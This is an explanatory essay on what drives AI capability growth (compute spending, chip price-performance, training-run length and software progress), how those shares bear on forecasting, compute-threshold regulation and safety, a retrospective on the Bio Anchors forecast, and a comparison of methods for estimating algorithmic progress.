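# Why understanding the drivers of AI capability progress matters for forecasting, regulation and safety

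## The inputs to AI progress and why their shares matter

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network on vast amounts of text, images or practice problems. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the network's outputs. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps it uses, which are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts.

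The best AI models of each year ("frontier" models) have improved fast because developers spend more money on computing, each dollar buys more of it, and researchers find better methods and training data. How much each of these contributes matters for forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute, export controls on chips, developers' rules for retesting their models, and proposals to slow the whole field down. People who work on the question generally hold that a better answer would lead to better decisions, which is plausible but needs an argument.

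### The inputs

Spending is the simplest input. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the cost of training a frontier model rises about 3.5x a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier run costs roughly $500 million, and they expect $1–10 billion for the next generation. Spending by whole companies shows similar growth. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

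The second input is chip price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales and prices that it has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures are based on the peak speeds in chip specifications, which real workloads don't reach.

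A developer can also run the same chips for longer. Training runs for frontier language models have grown about 1.4x longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Chips and methods keep improving during a run, so a developer planning a longer one would do better to start later with the improved versions. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

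Together these three inputs have raised the training compute of frontier language models about 5x a year since 2020. Bengio and colleagues use the same rate and note that, if it held until 2030, the largest models would get roughly 3,000 times today's compute. (Their summary gives a 125-fold rise by 2030, but at 5x a year that is three years of growth, while 3,000-fold is five.) An Epoch AI analysis of models since 2018 found that the number of chips in a training run rose 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where more chips account for about two fifths and longer runs for a third.

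Algorithms are the methods developers use to design and train a network. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one example. Data is the material the network trains on. Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets have grown about 2.5x a year, from billions to trillions of data points. They also report that models are approaching the limit of high-quality text on the public internet, which they estimate at about 10^13 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers can keep expanding their datasets with images and video, or with synthetic data, which models generate. Synthetic data works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

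Data is easy to count twice, because training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data it processes. The 5x therefore already includes growth in dataset size, though it does not include improvements in data quality. A cleaner or better-chosen dataset lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, just as a better algorithm does, and outsiders find the two effects hard to tell apart. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better algorithms and better data together. Many sources call this "algorithmic progress", but that term is better kept for the part that comes from algorithms alone.

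Computing power also has two uses outside the final training run. One is experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and basic research.

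Inference compute is the computing power that a trained model uses when it runs. Some of it goes to serving more users. But "reasoning" models, which developers began to release in late 2024, write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows 3–4x a year, while demand grows about 10x.

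Researchers often use one of two measures for what a model can do, since none of these quantities measures that. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. It is tracked in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many standard tests into one scale. Epoch AI has fixed GPT-5 at 150 on this scale, and only the differences between models are meaningful.

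### How the inputs multiply

The inputs to a training run fit into one equation:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × share of the year spent on the run × software efficiency

Spending here means the price of the chips used in the run. FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that a dollar's worth of those chips performs in a year. Software efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability has fallen since a base year. The equation is an accounting identity, so it is true by definition and does not describe cause and effect.

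At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10^10 FLOP per second, based on Epoch AI's figure converted to the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A billion dollars of these chips, running for a quarter of the year, could in theory perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If software had become twice as efficient since the base year, the run's effective compute would be about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, because a developer using the old software would have needed that much compute to train the same model.

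Growth rates multiply in the same way, provided that no factor is counted twice. For example, if the 3.5x annual rise in training cost measures the cost of chip time, it already includes the growth in run length. Dividing by that 1.4x growth leaves about 2.5x for the chips themselves. Then 2.5 × 1.49 × 1.4 comes to 5.2, close to the 5x that Epoch AI measures directly. The figures cover slightly different years, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the estimates for the physical inputs are reasonably consistent.

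In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for the industry's stock of hardware, so run length is not a factor. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10x a year. They also warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. Most of that uncertainty is in the figure for algorithms. Bengio and colleagues give 2–6x a year for what they call algorithmic efficiency, and replacing the 3 with that range gives a total of 7.5x to 22.5x a year.

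Two hypothetical worlds illustrate why the factors matter even when their product is known. In world A, training compute grows 5x a year and software improves 2x. In world B, the figures are reversed. Effective compute grows 10x a year in both, so someone who watched only the abilities of the best models would see no difference. Then training compute stops growing in both worlds, perhaps because investors lose patience or a treaty forbids larger runs.

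| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute per year | 5x | 2x |
| Software progress per year | 2x | 5x |
| Growth of effective compute per year | 10x | 10x |
| Gain in the three years after training compute stops growing | 8x | 125x |
| Training compute, three years on, for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Time until a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match today's leader | 6.6 years | 2.9 years |

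If growth had continued, either world would have gained 1,000x in those three years. In A nearly all of that gain is lost, while in B an eighth of it remains. The last two rows matter even if growth continues, because they depend only on software. They assume that the smaller developer gets the same software as everyone else and never buys another chip.

The example assumes for simplicity that software progress does not depend on compute. But researchers need compute to find and test new methods, so a halt would probably slow software progress too, and the true gains afterward could be well below 8x and 125x.

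### Who needs the split

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Splitting the trend into its inputs lets the forecaster check that assumption for each one, and for some inputs there is an answer. Run length will stop contributing near 2027 if Epoch AI is right about the nine-month ceiling. The 5x growth would then fall to about 3.6x unless developers buy chips faster to compensate, which they may well do. Spending can keep growing for longer, but not indefinitely. At 3.5x a year, the cost of a run would rise from $500 million to about $21 billion in three years. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers, so they could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share. After that, the world would have to make chips faster than it does now. Epoch AI thinks this faster production would take dramatic economic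 changes, since capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

Electricity looks less pressing. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts, and judge that American construction plans can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts. Nobody has a comparable schedule for software progress, because there are no factory orders to check, so forecasting is harder for those who believe in world B than for those who believe in world A.

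Regulators need an input that they can measure and control, and some inputs are much easier to measure and control than others. Chips are physical objects made by a small number of manufacturers. They fill large buildings and draw a lot of power, and a developer can calculate the training compute of a run before starting it. Algorithms are ideas that spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and customs checks can't detect them. Data falls in between. Rules therefore tend to apply to compute, but how well they work also depends on software, which they don't cover. In world B, within three years, models as capable as those a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP was meant to cover would fall below that threshold by a factor of 125.

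Bengio and colleagues raise this worry themselves. They write that, at the upper end of current estimates, developers could reach equivalent capabilities with 10–100x less compute by 2030, and that rules will have to adapt or be robust to such changes. If anything, their estimate of the reduction is too low. A 10–100x reduction over four years is about 2–3x a year, which is in the lower part of their own range. At 6x a year, the reduction would be roughly 1,300x.

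Safety teams at developers and government institutes need to know who will have a dangerous capability, when, and with how much warning. If progress comes from spending, they can be fairly comfortable, because only a few companies can afford it and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, in plain view. Progress from software comes with less warning and spreads further. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes the bad case: if software progress is fast and others can easily copy it, then soon after frontier models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, the novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

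The large share of research budgets spent on experiments supports the same conclusion. A follower who knows which experiments worked can skip the failures, and so pays closer to the $500 million than to the $5 billion. In one dangerous field, cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 6–7 months behind closed ones. A safety team can use that figure to estimate how long it has, but to predict whether the lag will shrink, it also needs to know whether followers are catching up through chips, their own research or copying.

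Inference compute complicates pre-release testing. A model that fails a dangerous-capability test when given little inference compute may pass it later when given more, without any new training.

### Entangled and badly measured inputs

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption behind all this, that the inputs are separate enough to have shares. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments because, as Epoch AI notes, it takes a lot of compute to check whether a method still works at scale. So some of the progress credited to software depended on compute too. Developers can also use inference compute to improve their data, by having a model generate synthetic data. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The usual accounting counts only the compute used to train the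 small model, so the contribution of the compute that made the stronger model is recorded as an efficiency gain.

The inputs are also hard to measure. Developers often do not disclose the training compute of their models, and Ho points out that there is hardly any public data on the compute used in post-training, the later stages in which a model learns, among other things, to reason. His best guess for software progress is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Training compute is the best-measured input, but even it can be a misleading guide to capability. OpenAI had raised it about 100x with each numbered generation of its GPT models until GPT-5, which Epoch AI treats as an exception to the trend. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but did better on a range of tests.

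How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If software improves somewhere between 2x and 5x a year, a three-year halt in compute growth could still leave a gain of anywhere from 8x to 125x, a range so wide that it is of almost no use to a treaty negotiator. The same estimate is enough for a legislator to conclude that a fixed threshold will go out of date and that the law should provide for revising it, because that is true at either end of the range. Rough shares may already be good enough if most real decisions are like the legislator's, but if most are like the negotiator's, the split is still too uncertain to guide them.

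## The Bio Anchors forecast and the factor it got wrong

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast AI progress by splitting it into its inputs. Her draft report, usually known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, and her median date was around 2050. Several years of data on the inputs now suggest that she was roughly right about money and chips but badly wrong about software.

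### The compute requirement

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16, because the network designs of 2020 still seemed crude.

Cotra next estimated how large such a model would be. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter (adjustable number) each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. She settled on roughly 30 FLOP per second per parameter from these ranges. That gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

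The training requirement then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. The constants K and α, which researchers had estimated from existing networks, describe how much more training data a larger network needs. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A model that learns to handle customer-service calls gets feedback within seconds or minutes. But Cotra thought a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, in which case the horizon could be years too.

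She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Her median requirement ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon. The requirement is proportional to the horizon, H, and a year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the horizon alone can produce a spread of seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Cotra based three "anchors" for the requirement on short, medium and long horizons, then added three more. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and another was the computation in all animal nervous systems over the history of evolution. The last assumed a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. According to Epoch AI's summary of the method, she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were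 much too low.

### From the requirement to a date

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the forecast by the blogger Scott Alexander. The horizon-based anchors were therefore 8 to 15 orders of magnitude higher. To estimate how fast developers would close the gap, Cotra projected growth in spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. She could then compare the effective compute a developer could afford in each future year with her probability distribution for the compute required.

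This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors*. Other accounts put the median at 2050 or 2053. When Cotra shared the draft, she warned that she had worked mostly on the structure of the model and had not pinned down many of the inputs.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published an extended version in 2023. Open Philanthropy's account of it uses the accounting equation for effective compute, without the run-length term. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

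He added feedback from AI to AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he kept Cotra's method for estimating the requirement but divided research on chips and software into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over, speeding up progress. Alexander says this change brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. The feedback can't explain why AI has moved faster than Cotra expected, because it had barely started in the years for which there are data.

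### Forecast and measured growth

In 2025, John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using growth rates that Epoch AI had measured since the model's release. Alexander also uses the report card to assess Cotra's forecast, because the two models share most of their inputs.

Both forecasters came close on spending and on chip price-performance, which is impressive for Cotra, who wrote before the boom in data-centre construction. Neither accounted for longer training runs, which contributed about 1.4x a year. They assumed software would improve about 1.3x a year, but Epoch AI measured 3x. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, while measured growth was 10.7x.

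Alexander's essay gives 3.6x both as the forecast for effective compute and as the measured growth of physical compute, before any gain from software. These figures can both be right, because a forecast of 3.6x with 1.3x from software leaves about 2.8x for physical compute. The measured 3.6x is 1.3 times that, which is about the error one would expect from leaving out run length.

Crox's own comparison is harsher, though. He took the forecast from the settings of Davidson's interactive model, where effective compute grows only about 2.5x a year, and compared it with a measured 12x. With the same software term, 2.5x leaves about 1.9x for physical compute, less than half of the 4–5x he cites from Epoch AI, so this version of the forecast was poor on hardware too. Software is the largest single error in both comparisons, but its share of the total error depends on which version of the forecast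 is used.

### One study of image classifiers

The software term came mainly from one paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by Hernandez and Brown (2020). In 2012, a network called AlexNet made a breakthrough on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading open-source networks from 2012 to 2019, trained each one only until it matched AlexNet's original performance, and recorded the FLOP this took. The 2019 network, EfficientNet B0, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Across the six networks, the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

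A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7x a year, so even this figure was well below 3x. Cotra then lowered it further. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test such as ImageNet, but not yet for transformative AI. Progress toward transformative AI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" here and said that some readers would adjust in the other direction.

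They would have been right to. By 2019 AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and the method measures only how cheaply newer networks can reach it. It can't register improvements that matter mostly for harder tasks or larger models. Alexander reports that later research found estimates of software progress to differ by a factor of ten depending on whether the task was easy or hard, and the frontier of AI consists of hard tasks. (Some later estimates for language models are well above 3x.)

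Cotra's adjustment contributed less to the error than the study itself. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1.7x down to 1.3x accounts for just under a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the rest was already in the best evidence she had. The other quantitative survey she knew of, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), mostly predates modern neural networks. A colleague who knew its results told her they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months, or about 1.3x to 1.9x a year.

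### What the error does to the date

At a constant rate of growth, the time needed to close a gap is

years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log10(growth per year)

This example assumes a gap of ten orders of magnitude, which is within the range of Cotra's anchors. The table uses Alexander's version of the forecast and corrects its inputs one at a time.

| Inputs | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to cross ten orders of magnitude | Years for each further order of magnitude |
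|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6x | 18.0 | 1.8 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.6x | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| Only software corrected | 8.3x | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 9.7 | 1.0 |

Correcting the software estimate alone shortens the forecast by seven years, and correcting everything else as well shortens it by only one more. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 77% of the error. Using the growth rates in Crox's text (2.5x forecast, 12x measured), software accounts for a little over half of the error.

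An error of a factor of 2.3 in yearly software growth (1.3x instead of 3x) compounds over a forecast that spans decades. After ten years, software has improved about 14-fold at 1.3x a year and about 59,000-fold at 3x.

The compute requirement also matters, so the table's last column covers it. Alexander plays this down, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. But this argument is about averages and doesn't establish that the middle anchor is correct. At the forecast rate of growth, it takes nearly 13 years to cover the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short and long horizons, which is more than the whole error in the growth rates. Faster growth makes the requirement less important, but covering the same gap still takes about seven years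 at 10.7x.

### The corrected date of 2030

Alexander writes that once Crox puts Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gives a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one or two inputs were bad. But the growth rates account for only part of Crox's revision. They moved the date when AI could do practically all economic work from about 2040 to late 2034.

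The rest came from a lower compute requirement. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which suggested that full automation was closer than Davidson had assumed. He therefore reduced the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This change alone moves the date to 2032, a slightly larger effect than that of the growth rates. Crox admits that the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data.

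The 2030 date is what the model produces with inputs updated in 2025, and it is unconfirmed because AGI has not arrived. Alexander's evidence for it is that it "matches the current vibes", but the people behind those vibes have watched the same trends, and some use descendants of the same model. The data since 2020 provide a test of Cotra's growth rates but much less evidence about her compute requirement, which nobody can check directly until someone trains a transformative model.

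### Was the method sound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected AI much sooner, rejected the approach. He did not believe that the amount of computation in brains, let alone in the evolutionary history of nematode worms (which dominate the evolution anchor), could show how much an artificial system would need. He also expected new methods that the forecast's assumption of steady algorithmic progress could not represent. Alexander compares this to aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 at any price.

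Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this critique is directed at assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make, about how developers would build transformative AI and how directly her compute estimates translate into dates. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, and a forecast with 10% on 2031 does not fail if AI arrives in 2030. But the defence is less help to someone who had to decide in 2020 how urgently to prepare and would naturally have looked at the median.

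Alexander thinks the evidence so far favors Cotra over Yudkowsky on new methods. Performance has kept improving fairly smoothly with effective compute. The main exception is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which he considers too small a break from the trend to prove Yudkowsky right. Others think it is just the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because developers got large gains without the usual growth in training compute.

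The dispute is hard to settle because almost any invention can be counted as software progress after the fact. If a new method lets a developer reach an old capability with a tenth of the compute, a forecaster can record it as a 10x gain and keep the model, but that would not have helped anyone in 2020 predict the gain. Yudkowsky also argued, without relying on any particular invention, that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Alexander grants that this was a good reason to expect AI earlier than Cotra did, even though the existing methods turned out to be the ones that sped up. Yudkowsky's doubts about the compute requirement are as hard to dismiss now as when he wrote.

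A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, complained more narrowly that the model looked elaborate but depended on one or two inputs. He mainly meant Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing, and there he seems to have been wrong, since chip prices were among the better parts of the forecast. But he also remarked in passing that the software term rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had by her own account spent the least time on that term. He concluded that she had worked on the wrong things.

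He was right, and the point still holds for anyone building such a model today. In its analysis of run length, Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x a year for chip price-performance and 2x to 6x a year for software. The software interval is nearly seven times as wide on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters should put most of their effort into software or the compute requirement.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. He thought the model needed probability distributions that change over time and was overconfident without them. He also guessed, with two more years of data than Cotra had, that software would improve faster than she assumed. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis with such distributions might have shown that the software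 term was crucial.

It probably would have shown that the term mattered, but it is less clear that it would have produced a better forecast. Cotra did publish conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess, and Epoch AI later built a similar model in which users can adjust the investment, price-performance, software and requirement. But somebody still has to choose the ranges. If Cotra had based hers on the halving times of 13 to 36 months, the time to cross ten orders of magnitude would have ranged from about 14 to 18 years, which excludes the 11 years that result from the measured 3x. To include it, she would have needed a range much wider than her evidence suggested, on the grounds that two studies of mostly unrelated tasks were weak evidence about frontier AI.

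Some critics suspect that the inputs hardly mattered, because a respectable foundation would never publish a shocking date. They suspect that if Cotra had put software progress at 3x, she would have adjusted something else, without intending to deceive, until the median was comfortably far off again. They point out that when she shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, she moved in the same direction as the opinions of people around her, and attributed the change more to further thought and discussion than to new events.

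The suspicion is hard to disprove, but it doesn't fit the software term very well. Cotra used the most relevant study available, explained why she lowered its figure and told readers that they might prefer to raise it. Without her adjustment, the 18 years in the table become 15, a change far too small to move the median from 2052 to 2030. Such a bias is more likely to be in the compute requirement. A modeller can easily defend changing that requirement by four orders of magnitude, which moves the date by seven years at the forecast rate of growth.

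## Measuring how much progress comes from algorithms, data and scale

When Cotra estimated software progress, she had only one study to draw on, and it covered image classifiers. Researchers have since produced several estimates for language models, with central values from 3x to 20x a year and very wide error bars. They also disagree about what the estimates measure. The gains may come from better algorithms, from better data, or from older inventions, rather than new ones, that save more compute now that training runs are larger.

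The usual methods can't separate the sources of software progress because they measure it as a remainder. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement in AI models can be explained by growth in training compute, and credit the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth as the part of economic growth that more labour and capital can't explain.

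### Tracking the least compute for a fixed capability

The simpler way to estimate the remainder is to pick a capability level, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test), and list the models that reach it. The researcher keeps each model that needed less training compute than any before it, plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fits a line. The slope gives the yearly rate of software progress. Hernandez and Brown used a version of this method with AlexNet's score as the capability level.

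Aaron Scher estimated catch-up algorithmic progress for language models released from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He estimated a separate rate for each capability level. The median rate was 16x a year, but the mean was about 60x when he weighted the levels subjectively.

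The same data can give 16x or 60x, depending on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a much larger difference among image classifiers. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or about 3x a year. For 88% accuracy, close to the best at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000x a year.

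Rates like that are artefacts of small samples. Few models reach the highest levels, so two unusual ones can determine the estimated rate. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. More likely, xAI used a lot of compute for the result it got.

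Even with perfect data, this method would measure only what Scher calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better software brings to the most capable models. The two can differ a lot because of distillation, which lets a developer match an old capability with very little compute but, as Ho points out, doesn't help developers already training at the largest scale to go further. Scher's figures are therefore relevant to how soon a smaller developer can match today's leaders, but they would be a poor choice for the software term in a forecast of the leaders' own progress.

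### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The other method uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI fitted such a law, with an added term for the passage of time, to 231 language models. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. Their formula was roughly

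loss = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is a loss that no model can get below. The two q terms stand for software quality. If q_D doubles, a developer gets the same benefit from half the data. The researchers assumed that both q terms grow at a constant yearly rate and found the constants that best fit the 231 models. They then calculated how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same loss.

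They found that the requirement halves every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x, and about 22,000x in total between 2012 and 2023. They called this algorithmic progress, although better data would also raise the q terms. They also estimated that 60–95% of the improvement in performance came from larger models and datasets, and 5–40% from new algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives a range of 2–6x a year, which comes from a 2024 study, apparently this one.

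*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, by MIT researcher Parker Whitfill (2025), describes a serious weakness in the method. The formula gives every developer the same software quality in a given year, although some have better methods than others. These differences distort the estimates because they are related to how much data and compute each developer uses. Developers choose the size of a run after seeing how well their methods work.

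The resulting error can go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also collect the most data, the fit attributes some of their advantage to data and underestimates the contribution of software. But a developer with excellent methods may collect less data because it is already ahead, in which case the fit overestimates software's contribution. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

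He also had a hint about which error occurred. Other researchers measured β, the benefit of more data, with the algorithm held fixed and found about 0.37, while the 2024 study's value is about 0.04. The rate of software progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too high. Dividing 2.8x a year by nine on a logarithmic scale leaves about 12% a year.

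Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the experiments differ from the 2024 study in many other ways. That study attributes the low β to the scale of the models in its dataset. The figure of 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with individual cases. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Ho estimates that this implies progress of 2–5x a year. Still, Ho says the criticism could be "quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper.

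A later study avoids part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within a family, the models share a recipe and differ in size, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. This gave a slope k, the rise in score per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The researchers used k to subtract the effect of compute from the scores of frontier models, and found that the remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year:

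yearly software progress = exp(change in b ÷ k) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6x

The result depends on k, which comes from just twelve models. The first two Llama families imply 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20x. If extra compute seems to have done little for a family, the method attributes almost all of that family's improvement to software. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but could not find a good reason to leave it out. They excluded distilled models, which makes their 6x closer to frontier progress than Scher's estimates. As in the 2024 study, they had to assume that better software saves the same factor of compute in small and large runs, and they did not have enough data to test this.

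### The estimates compared

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. The table includes both the estimate Ho takes from this paper and the judgement he formed after reviewing the literature.

| Source | Method | Central estimate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024 study) | Scaling law with time term | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
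| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability score, slope from Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x across families |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Least compute for a fixed capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| MIRI (2025) | Least compute for a fixed capability | 16x (median); overall guess 20x | 2x to 200x (80%, for the overall guess) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Model of time horizon | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
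| Epoch AI (Ho, 2026) | Judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

The 2024 study's original interval was equivalent to about 1.8x to 5.3x, but it became much wider when the researchers recalculated it with updated data. Most of the other estimates barely cover post-training. Ho's 10x estimate is meant to include it, but he suggests his answer could change from day to day.

Ho doubts it is a coincidence that different approaches all allow for rapid progress. This is partly fair, but the approaches share a good deal. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and Ho worked on two of the other studies. The table supports little more than "probably several times a year".

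*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3x a year, the same rate as in the 2024 study. This does not confirm the earlier result, because the new figure measures the fall in the cost of *running* a model of a given quality, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and, as far as possible, competition between sellers. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the main cause of this fall is distillation of ever better large models into small ones, which reveals little about how cheaply a developer could train the large ones.

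Byrnes also doubts a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because he suspects that some of it is double-counted. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and utilization falls from 60% to 40% in the larger cluster. Its engineers then restore utilization to 60%. They might well record this as a 1.5x gain from better software, but anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in compute counts the same chips twice. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has overseen the training of many. But Byrnes's point about double-counting is right, however much of the 4x it explains.

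### Testing algorithms one at a time

All of these estimates come from models that developers happened to build. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments to identify the inventions behind the 22,000x estimated in the 2024 study. The inventions they found accounted for far less than that.

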